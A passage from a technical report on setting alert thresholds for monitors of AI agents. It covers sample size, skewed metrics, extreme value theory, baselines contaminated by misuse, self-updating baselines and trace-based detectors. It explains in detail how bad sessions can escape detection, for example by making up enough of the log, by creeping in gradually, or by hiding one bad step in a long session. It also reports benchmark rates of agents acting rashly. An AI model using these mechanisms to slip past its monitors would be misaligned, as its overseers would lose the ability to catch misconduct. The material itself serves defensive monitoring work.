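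The assumption also requires the operator to calculate the score the same way when setting the threshold and when monitoring. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated an inventory of 17 agents and monitored the average drift in their reasoning. A common calibration method, which compares two halves of the baseline with each other, raised a mild alert for roughly 90% of the high-risk agents that had not changed. They traced this to a mismatch in sample sizes, which they removed by calibrating on the statistic used in production. The 90% comes from simulated data, but the mechanism is general. If the shop's sessions have a standard deviation of 2 records, averages over 250 sessions have a standard deviation of about 0.13 and averages over 50 have one of about 0.28, so a threshold derived from the larger batches is much too tight for the smaller ones.

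Exchangeability fails when the log is unrepresentative. If the shop's log comes from the month of account merging, a threshold at the tenth-highest score still corresponds to a rate of about 1%, but that rate applies to merging sessions. A longer log from that month would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Hulsman describes tolerance regions as bounding the probability of a "non-representative calibration set", but the phrase refers to an unlucky random sample, so the bound doesn't cover a log from another model or season.

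Even with a representative log, the guarantee applies to the overall mix of sessions, not to each kind of session. An overall rate of 1% could combine a rate of 0% for delivery queries with 4% for refunds.

### Normal behaviour that the log missed

Alerts that fire on anything new, such as NabaOS's alert for the first use of a tool or domain, raise false alarms for every normal activity that did not occur during the baseline period.

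An activity that occurs in 1 of 500 sessions is absent from a log of 1,000 with probability

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.135, or 13.5%

It takes about 1,500 sessions to reduce the chance of missing the activity to 5%. But an agent may have many rare activities. If it has 20, each with the same frequency and independent of the others, a log of 1,000 sessions has only about a 5% chance of containing them all. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend at least 500 distinct reasoning traces for a high-risk agent's baseline. A random sample of that size would miss any given one of these activities 37% of the time.

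For activities that follow the calendar, the chance of appearing in the logs depends on the number of days covered rather than the number of sessions. A randomly placed two-week window misses a job that runs once every 30 days with probability 16/30, or 53%, however many sessions the agent runs. A four-week window misses it 7% of the time. This is a better reason to choose the long end of the vendors' two-to-four-week range than any the vendors give, though even four weeks will usually miss a yearly sale.

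An operator can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n₁ is the number of kinds of session that occur exactly once in a log of n sessions, then

P(next session is of an unseen kind) ≈ n₁ / n

This is because a session removed at random from the log has no match among the rest only if its kind occurred once, which has a probability of n₁/n. Suppose the shop sorts 1,000 sessions by the sequence of tools called and finds 40 sequences that occur once each. About 4% of upcoming sessions will follow a sequence that is not in the log, so an alert on new sequences would start with about 13 false alarms a day. If 50 sequences occur once each after 5,000 sessions, the estimate falls to 1% and the alert is closer to being usable.

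The Good–Turing estimate also assumes exchangeable sessions, so it can't account for a month-end job at the shop when the log covers only the first half of the month.

### Why similar sessions count for less

A log of 1,000 sessions may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A business customer who writes every day about the same large account produces similar sessions each time, and an outage at the carrier can make every session that afternoon repeat its queries. For clusters of equal size, survey statisticians use this approximation:

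effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of sessions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same cluster, from 0 for unrelated sessions to 1 for identical ones. Let the shop's 1,000 sessions come from 50 customers with 20 each, and let ρ be 0.3:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 149

A threshold with a 1% target can then have a true alert rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 2%. The formula is exact for an average but only a rough guide for a threshold, where the relevant correlation is between sessions' chances of scoring above it. The operator has to estimate this correlation from the log, which is hard because few sessions score near the threshold.

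Test runs are an extreme case. Yagubyan's experiment produced 1,140 runs from only 19 tasks. An operator who repeats the same tasks learns how much the agent's behaviour varies on those tasks, but little about the range of requests customers will send.

### Three standard deviations on a skewed metric

Setting the threshold by sorting scores is safe but inefficient, because only the few highest sessions affect it. Setting it three standard deviations above the mean uses every session. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them exceed this threshold. With a log of 1,000 such scores, the true share of sessions above the threshold is between about 0.09% and 0.20% in nine logs out of ten. Sorting the same log with a 0.1% target gives a range of 0.005% to 0.30%.

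The gain depends on the normal distribution being a good description, and for many agent metrics it probably isn't. Tokens per session can't go below zero, but a difficult case can use ten times the usual number. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the metric is normal, often fits such data better. Take one whose logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1:

mean = e^0.5 = 1.65

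standard deviation = 1.65 × √(e − 1) = 2.16

threshold = 1.65 + 3 × 2.16 = 8.13

The natural logarithm of 8.13 is 2.10, and a normal variable is more than 2.10 standard deviations above its mean about 1.8% of the time. The rule therefore flags 13 times as many legitimate sessions as the operator expects, 180 instead of 14 in a month of 10,000. Even mild skew raises the alert rate. If the shop's token counts are lognormal with the earlier mean of 20,000 and standard deviation of 5,000, AWS's critical level of 35,000 tokens flags 0.8% of sessions, six times the expected share. Without assuming anything about the distribution, the operator can conclude only that at most 10% of sessions are more than three standard deviations above the mean.

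Taking logarithms before computing the mean and standard deviation restores the false positive rate of 0.135%. But in the example with σ = 1, it also moves the threshold from 8.1 to 20.1 times the median, which lowers recall because a bad session at 12 times the median no longer triggers an alert.

Monitoring several metrics at once adds false alarms. *Monitoring the Process Mean When Standards Are Unknown*, a paper on industrial quality control, criticises the standard textbook procedure for ignoring estimation error, assuming normality, and running two charts without allowing for the combined error. If each of the shop's five metrics has a false positive rate of 1% and they are independent, 4.9% of legitimate sessions raise at least one alert. Keeping the total near 1% requires a target of 0.2% for each metric, and about five times as many sessions for the same relative accuracy.

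### Thresholds from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, which models only the highest values, is a compromise between sorting scores and assuming a distribution for all of them. Dutch scientists turned to it after the North Sea flood of 1953, when they needed dikes high enough for waves that nobody had recorded.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply it to alerts. Their method first picks a moderately high level t, usually one that 2% of values exceed. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these values exceed t. The distribution has a scale σ and a shape γ, where a larger γ means a heavier tail. The threshold that a share q of values should exceed is

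z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

where N is the number of values above t. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 sessions use more than 30,000 tokens, and the fit gives σ = 3,000 and γ = 0.2. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 58,300 tokens. If γ were 0, it would be about 45,900, and if γ were 0.4, about 84,900.

The result is therefore sensitive to γ, which is hard to estimate. By the usual large-sample formula, its standard error is (1 + γ)/√N, or about 0.08 with 200 values above t. A log of 1,000 sessions has only 20 such values, which raises the standard error to about 0.27, so γ could plausibly be 0 or 0.4. Lowering t would give more values to fit, but, as *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains, it would also include ordinary values that bias the fit.

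Siffer and colleagues usually start with about 1,000 values and argue that the number is not critical, because the threshold improves as more data arrives. They tested this on simulated normal data with a target alert rate of 1 in 1,000, and the average error in the threshold became small for every starting size from 300 to 5,000. But a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the alert rate. For normal data, a threshold 5% too low raises the rate from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

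On real network traffic, they calibrated the method on 1,000 values from one day and ran it on the next day's traffic with q set to 1 in 10,000. It caught 86% of attack traffic with just under 4% false positives. That rate is not directly comparable to q, because it counts individual traffic flows while q applies to 50-millisecond windows. Still, it is far above the 0.01% an operator might have expected from q.

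The basic method requires a distribution that doesn't change. A variant subtracts a moving average to allow for drift, but its thresholds can still reflect an unrepresentative period. Siffer and colleagues ran the variant on satellite measurements of a magnetic field that had many upward peaks in the first 8,000 minutes but not afterwards. The upper threshold stayed high because the method kept using the early peaks. An agent monitor calibrated while the shop was merging accounts would behave the same way. The researchers suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, which would fix this.

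### Estimated limits in quality control

Factories have dealt with estimated thresholds for much longer than operators of AI agents have. A control chart plots measurements of a production process against limits, and Phase I is the equivalent of an agent's baseline period. *Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties* (Jensen et al., 2006), a review, points out that many studies evaluated charts as if the true mean and standard deviation were known, though users normally estimate both from a Phase I sample.

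Jones, Champ and Rigdon, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating a chart's parameters can cause many more false alarms and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. If the shop computes the three-standard-deviation threshold from 30 normally distributed sessions, the true false positive rate is anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Depending on which sessions are in the log, the threshold can be low enough to cause many false alerts or high enough to miss bad sessions.

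Factories often can't practically collect enough data to eliminate the problem. *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts* cites research that found an "unrealistically large" Phase I sample is needed to get the intended performance. Busy agents have an advantage because they can produce thousands of sessions in a week. An agent that runs twice a day lacks that advantage, as does any agent on the day after a model change.

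The usual remedy is to adjust the limits for the uncertainty. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), Gandy and Kvaløy do this by resampling. The shop would draw many artificial logs from the real one, recompute the threshold for each, and see how much the false positive rate varies. It would then raise the threshold until the rate is acceptable in, say, 90% of cases. The higher threshold again lowers recall, and resampling can't recreate behaviour that the original log missed.

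### Precision when bad sessions are rare

Even an accurate false positive rate doesn't determine precision, which also depends on the base rate. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all sessions, a share br are bad and raise an alert, and a share (1 − b)f are legitimate and raise one. Therefore

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a larger retailer's agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, one of them bad, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector produces an average of 0.8 correct alerts and 100 false ones a day, so its precision is about 0.8%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500.

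*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. Its example is a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches everything has a precision of 66%, and one that catches 70% has a precision of 58%. Precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate, since at 1 false alarm in 1,000 it is about 2% even with perfect detection.

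Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors tested on user behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some methods for system calls came close. He described his own input figures as subjective, and his evidence that people ignore an alarm that is wrong half the time came from industrial plants, not security teams. But the formula itself doesn't depend on those figures, and operators can put in their own. (A later section covers the precision that researchers have measured for agent detectors.)

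Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad sessions, as the next table shows for the larger retailer. The table assumes that legitimate scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that bad sessions' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms per day | Recall | Precision | Bad sessions missed per year |
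|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100 | 75% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 46% | 4% | 196 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1 | 24% | 19% | 279 |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% | 51% | 327 |

This detector has an excellent AUROC of 0.98, but when the threshold is strict enough for half its alerts to be correct, it misses nine out of ten bad sessions. Tightening the threshold to that point reduces false alarms from 100 a day to one every ten days, but raises misses from 91 to 327 a year. Reviewers see only the drop in false alarms.

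A language model that reviews the flagged sessions, as in Google's system, can ease the trade-off between false alarms and recall. Suppose the retailer adds one and keeps the lowest threshold. If the model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the bad sessions, five false alarms a day remain and overall recall is 71%. Raising the threshold alone until five a day remain would reduce recall to about 39%. These error rates are invented, and the gain shrinks if the model tends to misclassify the same sessions as the score.

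Repeated misuse also gives the operator more chances to detect it. If recall is 24% per session and the misses are independent, someone who misuses the agent in 20 sessions has a better than 99% chance of raising at least one alert. The misses often won't be independent, because a trick that keeps the score low once will usually keep it low every time.

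## Baselines that already contain the behaviour they should catch

All the figures in the previous section depend on the log containing no bad sessions. An operator can rarely be sure of that, because the log usually comes from before anyone was monitoring the agent.

### How bad sessions raise the threshold

Take again the employee who uses the support agent to copy customers' details, and suppose that each of these sessions reads 100 records. Legitimate sessions still average 10 records with a standard deviation of 2, so a clean log gives a threshold of 16. If a share ε of the logged sessions is bad, then

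mean = 10 + 90ε

variance = 4(1 − ε) + 90² × ε(1 − ε)

With 1% bad sessions, the mean rises only to 10.9, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 9.2, which raises the threshold to about 38. The threshold is about 74 with 5% bad sessions and just over 100 with 10%, at which point the employee's sessions no longer raise an alert.

Detection weakens well before 10%. At 5%, the employee's sessions still raise alerts, but anyone else can now read 70 records in a session without raising one.

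The 10% limit isn't peculiar to this example. Let the bad sessions all lie a distance D above the legitimate mean, and let D be so large that the spread of the legitimate sessions hardly matters. The overall mean is then εD above the legitimate one, and the standard deviation is D√(ε(1 − ε)). With a threshold k standard deviations above the mean, the bad sessions raise an alert only if

D > εD + kD√(ε(1 − ε))

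Dividing by D and rearranging gives

ε < 1 / (1 + k²)

The limit is 10% for k = 3 and 20% for k = 2. It doesn't depend on D, so sessions that read 10,000 records escape detection at the same share as sessions that read 100. This limit also gives the previous section's rule that at most 10% of sessions can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution.

Less extreme bad sessions stop raising alerts at a smaller share of the log. Including σ, the standard deviation of legitimate sessions, changes the limit to (1 − k²σ²/D²) / (1 + k²). Bad sessions that read 20 records therefore stop raising alerts once they make up 6.4% of the log.

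A percentile threshold fails earlier and more abruptly. If the shop sets its threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, ten sessions of 100 records are enough to put the threshold at 100. The threshold fails once the share of bad sessions reaches the share the operator wanted to flag. The table compares both methods with a third, explained below, that uses the median.

| Bad sessions in the log | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Top 1% of scores | Median + 3 scaled deviations |
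|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 15 | 16 |
| 1% | 38 | 100 | 16 |
| 5% | 74 | 100 | 17 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 40% | 178 | 100 | 29 |

Real bad sessions don't all have the same score. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a bound for percentile thresholds that allows for any mix of scores. If the log contains n₀ legitimate and n₁ bad sessions and the target rate is α, then

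false positive rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the logged bad sessions that score at or below the threshold. With 995 legitimate sessions, five bad ones that all score above the threshold (F = 0) and a target of 1%, the false positive rate is at most about 0.5%. In the opposite case, where all the bad sessions score low (F = 1), contamination can increase false alarms, but only slightly. Even 50 bad sessions in a log of 1,000 would raise the limit from 1% to just 1.05%.

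Contamination mostly shows up as fewer false alarms, so an operator who tracks only false alarms will mistake a contaminated baseline for an unusually good one.

When a baseline stores every tool sequence or network domain found in the log, a single bad session is enough to make its sequence or domain count as known.

### Using the median instead of the mean

Robust statistics are estimates that a minority of extreme values can't move far. The median, for example, stays the same whether the highest session reads 100 records or 10,000. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sessions from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.48 gives the standard deviation.

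With 10% bad sessions in the shop's log, the median is 10.3 records and the MAD is 1.54, so

threshold = 10.3 + 3 × 1.48 × 1.54 = 17.1

The employee's sessions are far above this. Even with 40% bad sessions, the threshold is only 29.

Thresholds based on the median and MAD raise more false alarms when the legitimate sessions are skewed or mix different kinds of work. For the lognormal metric in the previous section, the mean and standard deviation flagged 1.8% of legitimate sessions, while the median and MAD flag nearly 10%. Taking logarithms first fixes this, but mixed work is harder to handle. If the shop pools its delivery queries with refunds, which make up a quarter of sessions, the median-based threshold falls to about 14 records and flags 13% of refunds. The median and MAD are little affected by a high-scoring minority, whether its sessions are bad or just a different kind of work,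 so an operator who switches to them has more reason to group sessions by task.

More complicated detectors also have robust versions. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that used principal component analysis to learn the main patterns in network traffic. They tested how manipulated training data could make it miss later attacks, and developed a defence that uses an estimate less affected by outliers. The work predates language-model agents by more than a decade, but an agent's baseline built from live sessions can have the same weakness.

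Once more than half of the sessions are bad, the median reflects the bad behaviour, and no formula that uses only the log can correct this. Two shops could have the same numbers in their logs, with most sessions reading 100 records, one because its agent handles large business accounts and the other because a faulty prompt makes its agent open files it doesn't need. Any such formula would give both shops the same threshold.

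Comparing this month with an earlier one can't expose misconduct that began on the agent's first day, because no earlier month is clean. Robust statistics still can, if the misconduct is a minority of the sessions and scores high. Otherwise, the operator needs information from outside the log, such as a rule, a person's judgement or another company's data.

### How many anomalies ordinary agent logs contain

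The best available estimate comes from *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 31,264 runs from six open-weight models, using agents built on the OpenClaw framework and tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use that automatically checks whether an agent completed the task. Nobody attacked the agents or planted errors in the records, so any anomalies arose during ordinary work.

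A language model then labelled each run in stages. It first picked out runs that deserved a closer look, then decided whether each one fitted any of five kinds of anomaly, marked the step where the problem began, and checked the labels for consistency. The five kinds are:

- pressing on after signs that the agent lacks the ability or tools for the task
- changing something before resolving an important ambiguity
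- committing to a conclusion on weak evidence
- writing to an outside file or system too early
- ignoring an error and going on to riskier actions.

For example, an agent might create a file with placeholders for missing details and only then ask the user for them.

Of the 31,135 runs that completed their task, 2,904 (9.3%) had an anomaly. Only 129 runs failed, so cleaning a log like this one by keeping only the successful runs would remove very few runs.

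The true share of anomalous runs is uncertain. The labelling model relabelled the runs with a simpler procedure, and the team kept only its high-confidence labels. These marked 14.8% of the test runs as anomalous, ranging from 8% for GLM-4.5-Air to 20% for DeepSeek-R1. Two people then labelled 300 of the test runs without seeing the model's labels. After resolving their disagreements, they counted 25 anomalous runs, or 8.3%. The labelling model had flagged all 25 and another 20 that the people considered normal. The sample contains 50 runs from each model, and Liu and colleagues caution that it does not estimate how common anomalies are overall.

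About one anomalous run in twelve is a lot for a log that an operator might treat as clean. But most of these anomalies are careless work, not theft or sabotage, and many operators wouldn't count them all as bad sessions. The tasks also came from a benchmark, not from customers. The 10% limit assumes that anomalous runs have extreme scores, but an agent that writes a file too early may read an ordinary number of records, so 8% contamination doesn't mean that a threshold is close to that limit. The finding is more worrying for baselines that store sequences of actions, because they accept whatever occurred in the log.

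Serious misconduct can also last long enough to enter a log, as some of the 2026 incidents in a later section show.

### Removing known incidents and comparing time slices

Deleting known incidents before calculating the baseline is worth doing, but it helps only with incidents that someone has already found. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) shows how much can remain. The team recorded about 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, including attacks on forum software. They trained Anagram, a detector that learns short sequences of bytes from normal network packets, on the unfiltered traffic. It caught none of the attacks in the test data because it had already learned them as normal. Marking bad content with a list of known attack signatures raised detection only to between 17% and 20%.

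Cretu and colleagues then tried a method that needs no list of attacks. They divided the first 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate model on each. The 100 models voted on every packet in the next 100 hours. If too large a share classified a packet as abnormal, the team removed it from the training data. An attack that lasts one afternoon affects only the models trained on that afternoon's traffic, and the other models outvote them.

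With the cleaned data, Anagram caught every attack on all three servers. These are best-case results, because the team reported results at the voting threshold with the highest detection rate. Payl, the other detector tested, improved on every server, but its weaker scoring method still missed between 13% and 39% of attack packets.

False alarms also increased, with Anagram's false positive rate rising from 0.01% to 0.34% on one server. That server received about 656,000 packets in the test period, 70 of them attacks, so the higher rate means roughly 2,200 false alarms and a precision of about 3%. Cretu and colleagues planned to check the alerts automatically by sending them to a heavily instrumented copy of the server.

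For the shop, three-hour slices would contain only about 40 sessions each, so whole days are better. Voting would probably remove a single afternoon of misuse. It would also remove legitimate work that happens on only a few days, such as account merging, which would then raise alerts the next time it happened. Fewer slices make the problem worse. Anagram's false positive rate on one server was 0.09% with 100 slices and 0.30% with 20.

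The method fails when the bad behaviour is present most of the time. If the team removes packets that more than 35% of the models flag as abnormal, an attack stays in the data when at least 65% of the models have learned it as normal. When the researchers put one kind of attack into every slice, detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The shop's employee copies records every working day, which is much closer to this case than to the afternoon attack.

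Cretu and colleagues addressed this by sharing models of abnormal traffic between sites. A site that had learned an attack as normal could then remove whatever matched another site's model. In their tests, detection on the affected servers recovered from about 50% to 100%. The more careful comparison left false alarms almost unchanged but took 11 to 33 minutes. A quicker version took under half a minute but produced two to five times as many false alarms.

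This works only if some other site has seen the same attack and filtered it out. Two shops with similar support agents might help each other detect a trick that outsiders use on both, but not abuse by an employee who works at only one of them. Any comparison would also have to avoid sharing customers' data.

### Having people label the highest scores

Reading only the most suspicious sessions in a log may be enough, since reading them all is impractical. Bashari and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets, including credit card transactions and images. They mixed known outliers into the reference data, which corresponds to the log, and set thresholds in several ways. The table shows their averages for six image datasets with 5% contamination and a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection is relative to using the contaminated data without cleaning.

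| Treatment of the reference data | False positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Remove the top 5% of scores without checking them | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label 50 random cases and use only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |
| Label the 50 highest scores and remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove all outliers (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Without cleaning, the detector caught half as many outliers as it would have with clean data. Fifty labels recovered about four fifths of the difference, and all of it when contamination was 1%.

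Removing the top scores without checking them detects the most outliers only because it sets the threshold too low, which also produces more than three times the intended false alarms. The threshold is too low because the highest scores include unusual normal cases, which are deleted along with the outliers. This happened even though Bashari and colleagues removed exactly as many cases as there were outliers, a number that an operator wouldn't know. The small clean sample failed because, as the previous section explained, fewer than 50 cases can't support an alert at the 1% level.

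Contamination mattered less when the target false alarm rate was higher. When the target was 3% and contamination was 5%, the uncleaned data gave about 70% of the detection possible with clean data. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms therefore has some protection against a contaminated log.

The mathematical guarantee for this method requires the number of labels to be at most the target rate times the size of the log, though the method also worked with more labels in the experiments. For the shop's two-week log of 4,700 sessions and a 1% target, the limit is 47, so a reviewer reads the 47 sessions with the highest counts. If 1% of the sessions are the employee's, these are exactly the bad ones, and removing them cleans the log. If 5% are, the log contains 235 bad sessions, so 188 remain after the 47 are removed and the threshold stays at 100. A reviewer who finds that all 47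 are bad should therefore keep reading until legitimate sessions start to appear.

The approach depends on bad sessions tending to score high. Bashari and colleagues assume that nobody has designed the outliers to avoid high scores, and they note that the advantage shrinks as the detector gets worse at separating outliers from normal cases. If the shop reviewed only the sessions in which the agent read the most records, it would miss the one in which the agent read 12 records and then sent an email to a stranger's address. The shop can improve its chances by reviewing the highest-scoring sessions on several metrics, plus a small random sample.

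The experiments used the datasets' own labels, but reviewers also make mistakes. In the OpenClawBench sample, the two annotators initially disagreed on whether 22 of the 300 runs were anomalous, which is a large number given that only 25 turned out to be. The shop should therefore probably have two people read any session that would change the threshold.

### Checking the log against written rules

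A written specification doesn't depend on how common a behaviour is, so it can expose misconduct that fills the whole log. Before the shop calculates a baseline, it can check the old sessions against its rule about opening only the customer's own records. The employee's sessions break that rule whether they make up 1% of the log or 60%.

Even an incomplete specification is useful here, because every bad session it removes improves the baseline.

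When a simple rule can't describe a behaviour, the operator can give a language model a written guide and have it read the sessions. The closest test of this is also in OpenClawBench, where Liu and colleagues asked several models to find the anomalous runs among the 300 that people had labelled, first with minimal instructions and then with the full guide to the five kinds of anomaly.

| Model | Flagged without the guide | Anomalies caught | Flagged with the guide | Anomalies caught |
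|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 94 | 18 of 25 | 46 | 25 of 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 62 | 15 of 25 | 42 | 20 of 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 21 of 25 | 54 | 22 of 25 |

All three models flagged fewer runs and caught more anomalies with the guide. About half of the runs they flagged were still normal, so a person should check the results before deleting anything from the log. The guide barely helped the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, whose precision rose only from 17% to 18%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were just 25 anomalous runs. The people who labelled the runs used the same definitions as the guide, so the test shows that models can apply a written standard, but not that an operator's first attempt at writing one would be any good.

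A detector trained on a model's labels can repeat the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on machine-made labels. Its precision was 66% against labels of the same kind, but only 45% on the runs that people had labelled. An operator who judged the detector only by the machine's labels would overestimate its precision.

### Baselines that update themselves

Cleaning a log once isn't enough if rolling updates keep adding new sessions to the baseline, because undetected bad sessions enter along with the legitimate ones.

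Suppose the shop continuously recalculates its threshold from the last two weeks of logs, and a software update introduces a fault that makes one session in ten read 100 records. If the threshold is set at the top 1% of scores, alerts begin immediately. After about a day and a half, the faulty sessions make up 1% of the two-week window, so the threshold reaches 100 and the alerts stop. If the threshold is set at three standard deviations above the mean, they stop after about two weeks. In both cases the fault remains, but the team may assume that someone fixed it because the alerts ended.

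With the median and MAD, the threshold would settle at 17 and the alerts would continue. But they would also continue if the change were legitimate, for example because the shop had started serving business customers with long order histories.

Updating the baseline only with sessions that raised no alert has a similar drawback. If a new feature legitimately doubles the usual count from 10 records to 20, almost every session exceeds the old threshold of 16. The updates exclude those sessions, so the baseline never adjusts. A fault and a new feature can produce the same counts, so a person has to decide whether the flagged sessions should enter the baseline.

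Operators would like to avoid this work. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, aimed to remove the need for a human expert and studied the performance problems that full automation can cause. One risk is that an attacker deliberately influences what the baseline learns. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines detectors that compare new data with a continuously updated average. It finds mathematically that an attacker with unrestricted influence can corrupt such a detector, but that constraints such as limits on the attacker's share of traffic and on the false positive rate can make this arbitrarily difficult.

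Besides requiring approval for large cumulative shifts, the shop can limit how far each update may raise the threshold. If the limit is one record a week, a slow change shows up as a series of updates that all reach the limit. The limit also delays adjustment when the work really does change. In the month of account merging, the appropriate threshold jumps from 16 to 60. Raising it that far would take 44 weeks at one record a week, so someone would have to approve the change on the first day or accept false alarms all month.

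## Experiments with detectors trained on agent traces

Most of the baselines so far have been averages of simple counts, such as records read per session. Researchers have also trained detectors on whole traces to learn which tools an agent calls in what order, what it passes to them, or how its text usually continues. These detectors tend to do well on data similar to their training data. Only a few experiments have tested a detector on traces from another model, toolset or benchmark. In most of them the alert threshold failed, and in some the detector's scores also no longer reliably ranked abnormal traces above normal ones.

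### Learning the order and meaning of tool calls

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns a workflow from normal traces and needs only the tool calls and their results. One of their two test agents directs patients to departments at a clinic. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and collects a checklist from each one.

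TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. A tool's provisional level is its earliest position in any normal trace, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they agree across all traces. At the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the department tools on level 3. Tools on the same level may run in any order, since a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can get either the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first.

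The levels allow TraceAegis to cut each trace into short execution units. For example, the trace

keywords → triage → orthopaedics → psychiatry

becomes two units, keywords → triage → orthopaedics and keywords → triage → psychiatry. A language model then writes conditions for each unit. If past patients with knee pain or arm pain went to orthopaedics, those symptoms become the conditions for the orthopaedic unit.

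TraceAegis first checks the order of the calls in a new trace. Every unit must have occurred in the normal traces, so a session that opens a department's checklist before triage raises an alert. If the order is normal, a language model compares the patient's symptoms with the unit's conditions. This second check raises an alert if, for example, a patient with foot pain gets the ear, nose and throat checklist.

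The team generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests at a car maker. Half the abnormal traces follow a new sequence of calls, and the rest follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The main result is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 as its language model scored 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing, according to the results table (the paper's introduction swaps the two figures). DeepSeek-V3 judging the traces on its own scored 0.85 and 0.84. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis scored only 0.81 and 0.74, so an operator who changes the detector's language model also changes its error rate.

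Even the best of these scores would mean many false alarms in practice. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test of 300 legitimate and 300 abnormal traces per scenario, in which about 10 of the legitimate clinic traces (3%) and 21 of the legitimate purchasing traces (7%) raised an alert. If only 1% of sessions were bad, as in the shop's month, only about 23% of clinic alerts and 12% of purchasing alerts would be for bad sessions.

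The method is also vulnerable to contamination. Liu and colleagues state that new traces can add relations between tools in TraceAegis but never invalidate old ones, so the detector keeps whatever it learned from a bad trace. For example, if one logged session opened a checklist before doing anything else, the checklist tool would move to the top level and the algorithm would pull the triage tool up to join it. The order check would then accept the keyword, triage and checklist tools in any order. The levels have no protection against outliers, but the conditions are less exposed because the language model is instructed to remove outliers when it summarises them.

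TraceAegis has had one trial outside its own benchmark. Staff at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the detector caught 132 of the 140 sessions in which they had changed the order of steps. That agent follows five fixed stages, which suits a method based on that order. The shop's support agent follows a looser routine, so it would probably produce more new but harmless units.

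### One bad step among many

Detectors that give each session a single score have to combine its steps. A common approach is to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and average the embeddings over the session. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried three standard anomaly detectors on such averages. Their F1 scores were only 0.53 to 0.69 on a test set with nearly as many bad traces as good ones. According to Advani, the scores were low because averaging dilutes the bad steps.

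A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one step of a ten-step session is six standard deviations from normal, and the other nine are ordinary and independent of each other. The session average moves by 0.6 of a single step's standard deviation. Averages over ten steps have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, in the same units, so the session is only 1.9 standard deviations from normal and raises no alert at a threshold of three.

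Advani's own model reads the steps in order and also learns whether they fit the task. Its F1 was 0.92 on the same data, but it did worse on traces of 11 or more steps (0.87) than on traces of two to five steps (0.96). The model differs from the three simpler detectors in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from not averaging.

Scoring a session by its most unusual step avoids the dilution, but it isn't always the best choice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used this rule to find failed runs, although other ways of combining steps did better on most datasets in their comparison. One reason may be that a long normal session has more chances to contain an odd step.

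Advani trained the model only on normal traces but set the threshold using a validation set in which GPT-5 had written the anomalies. An operator with only a log of normal sessions couldn't set a threshold this way. Advani also tested the model on two outside collections of bad traces and reported recall of 86% and 92%. Neither collection contained normal traces, so these tests couldn't measure the false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

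### What the test sets contain

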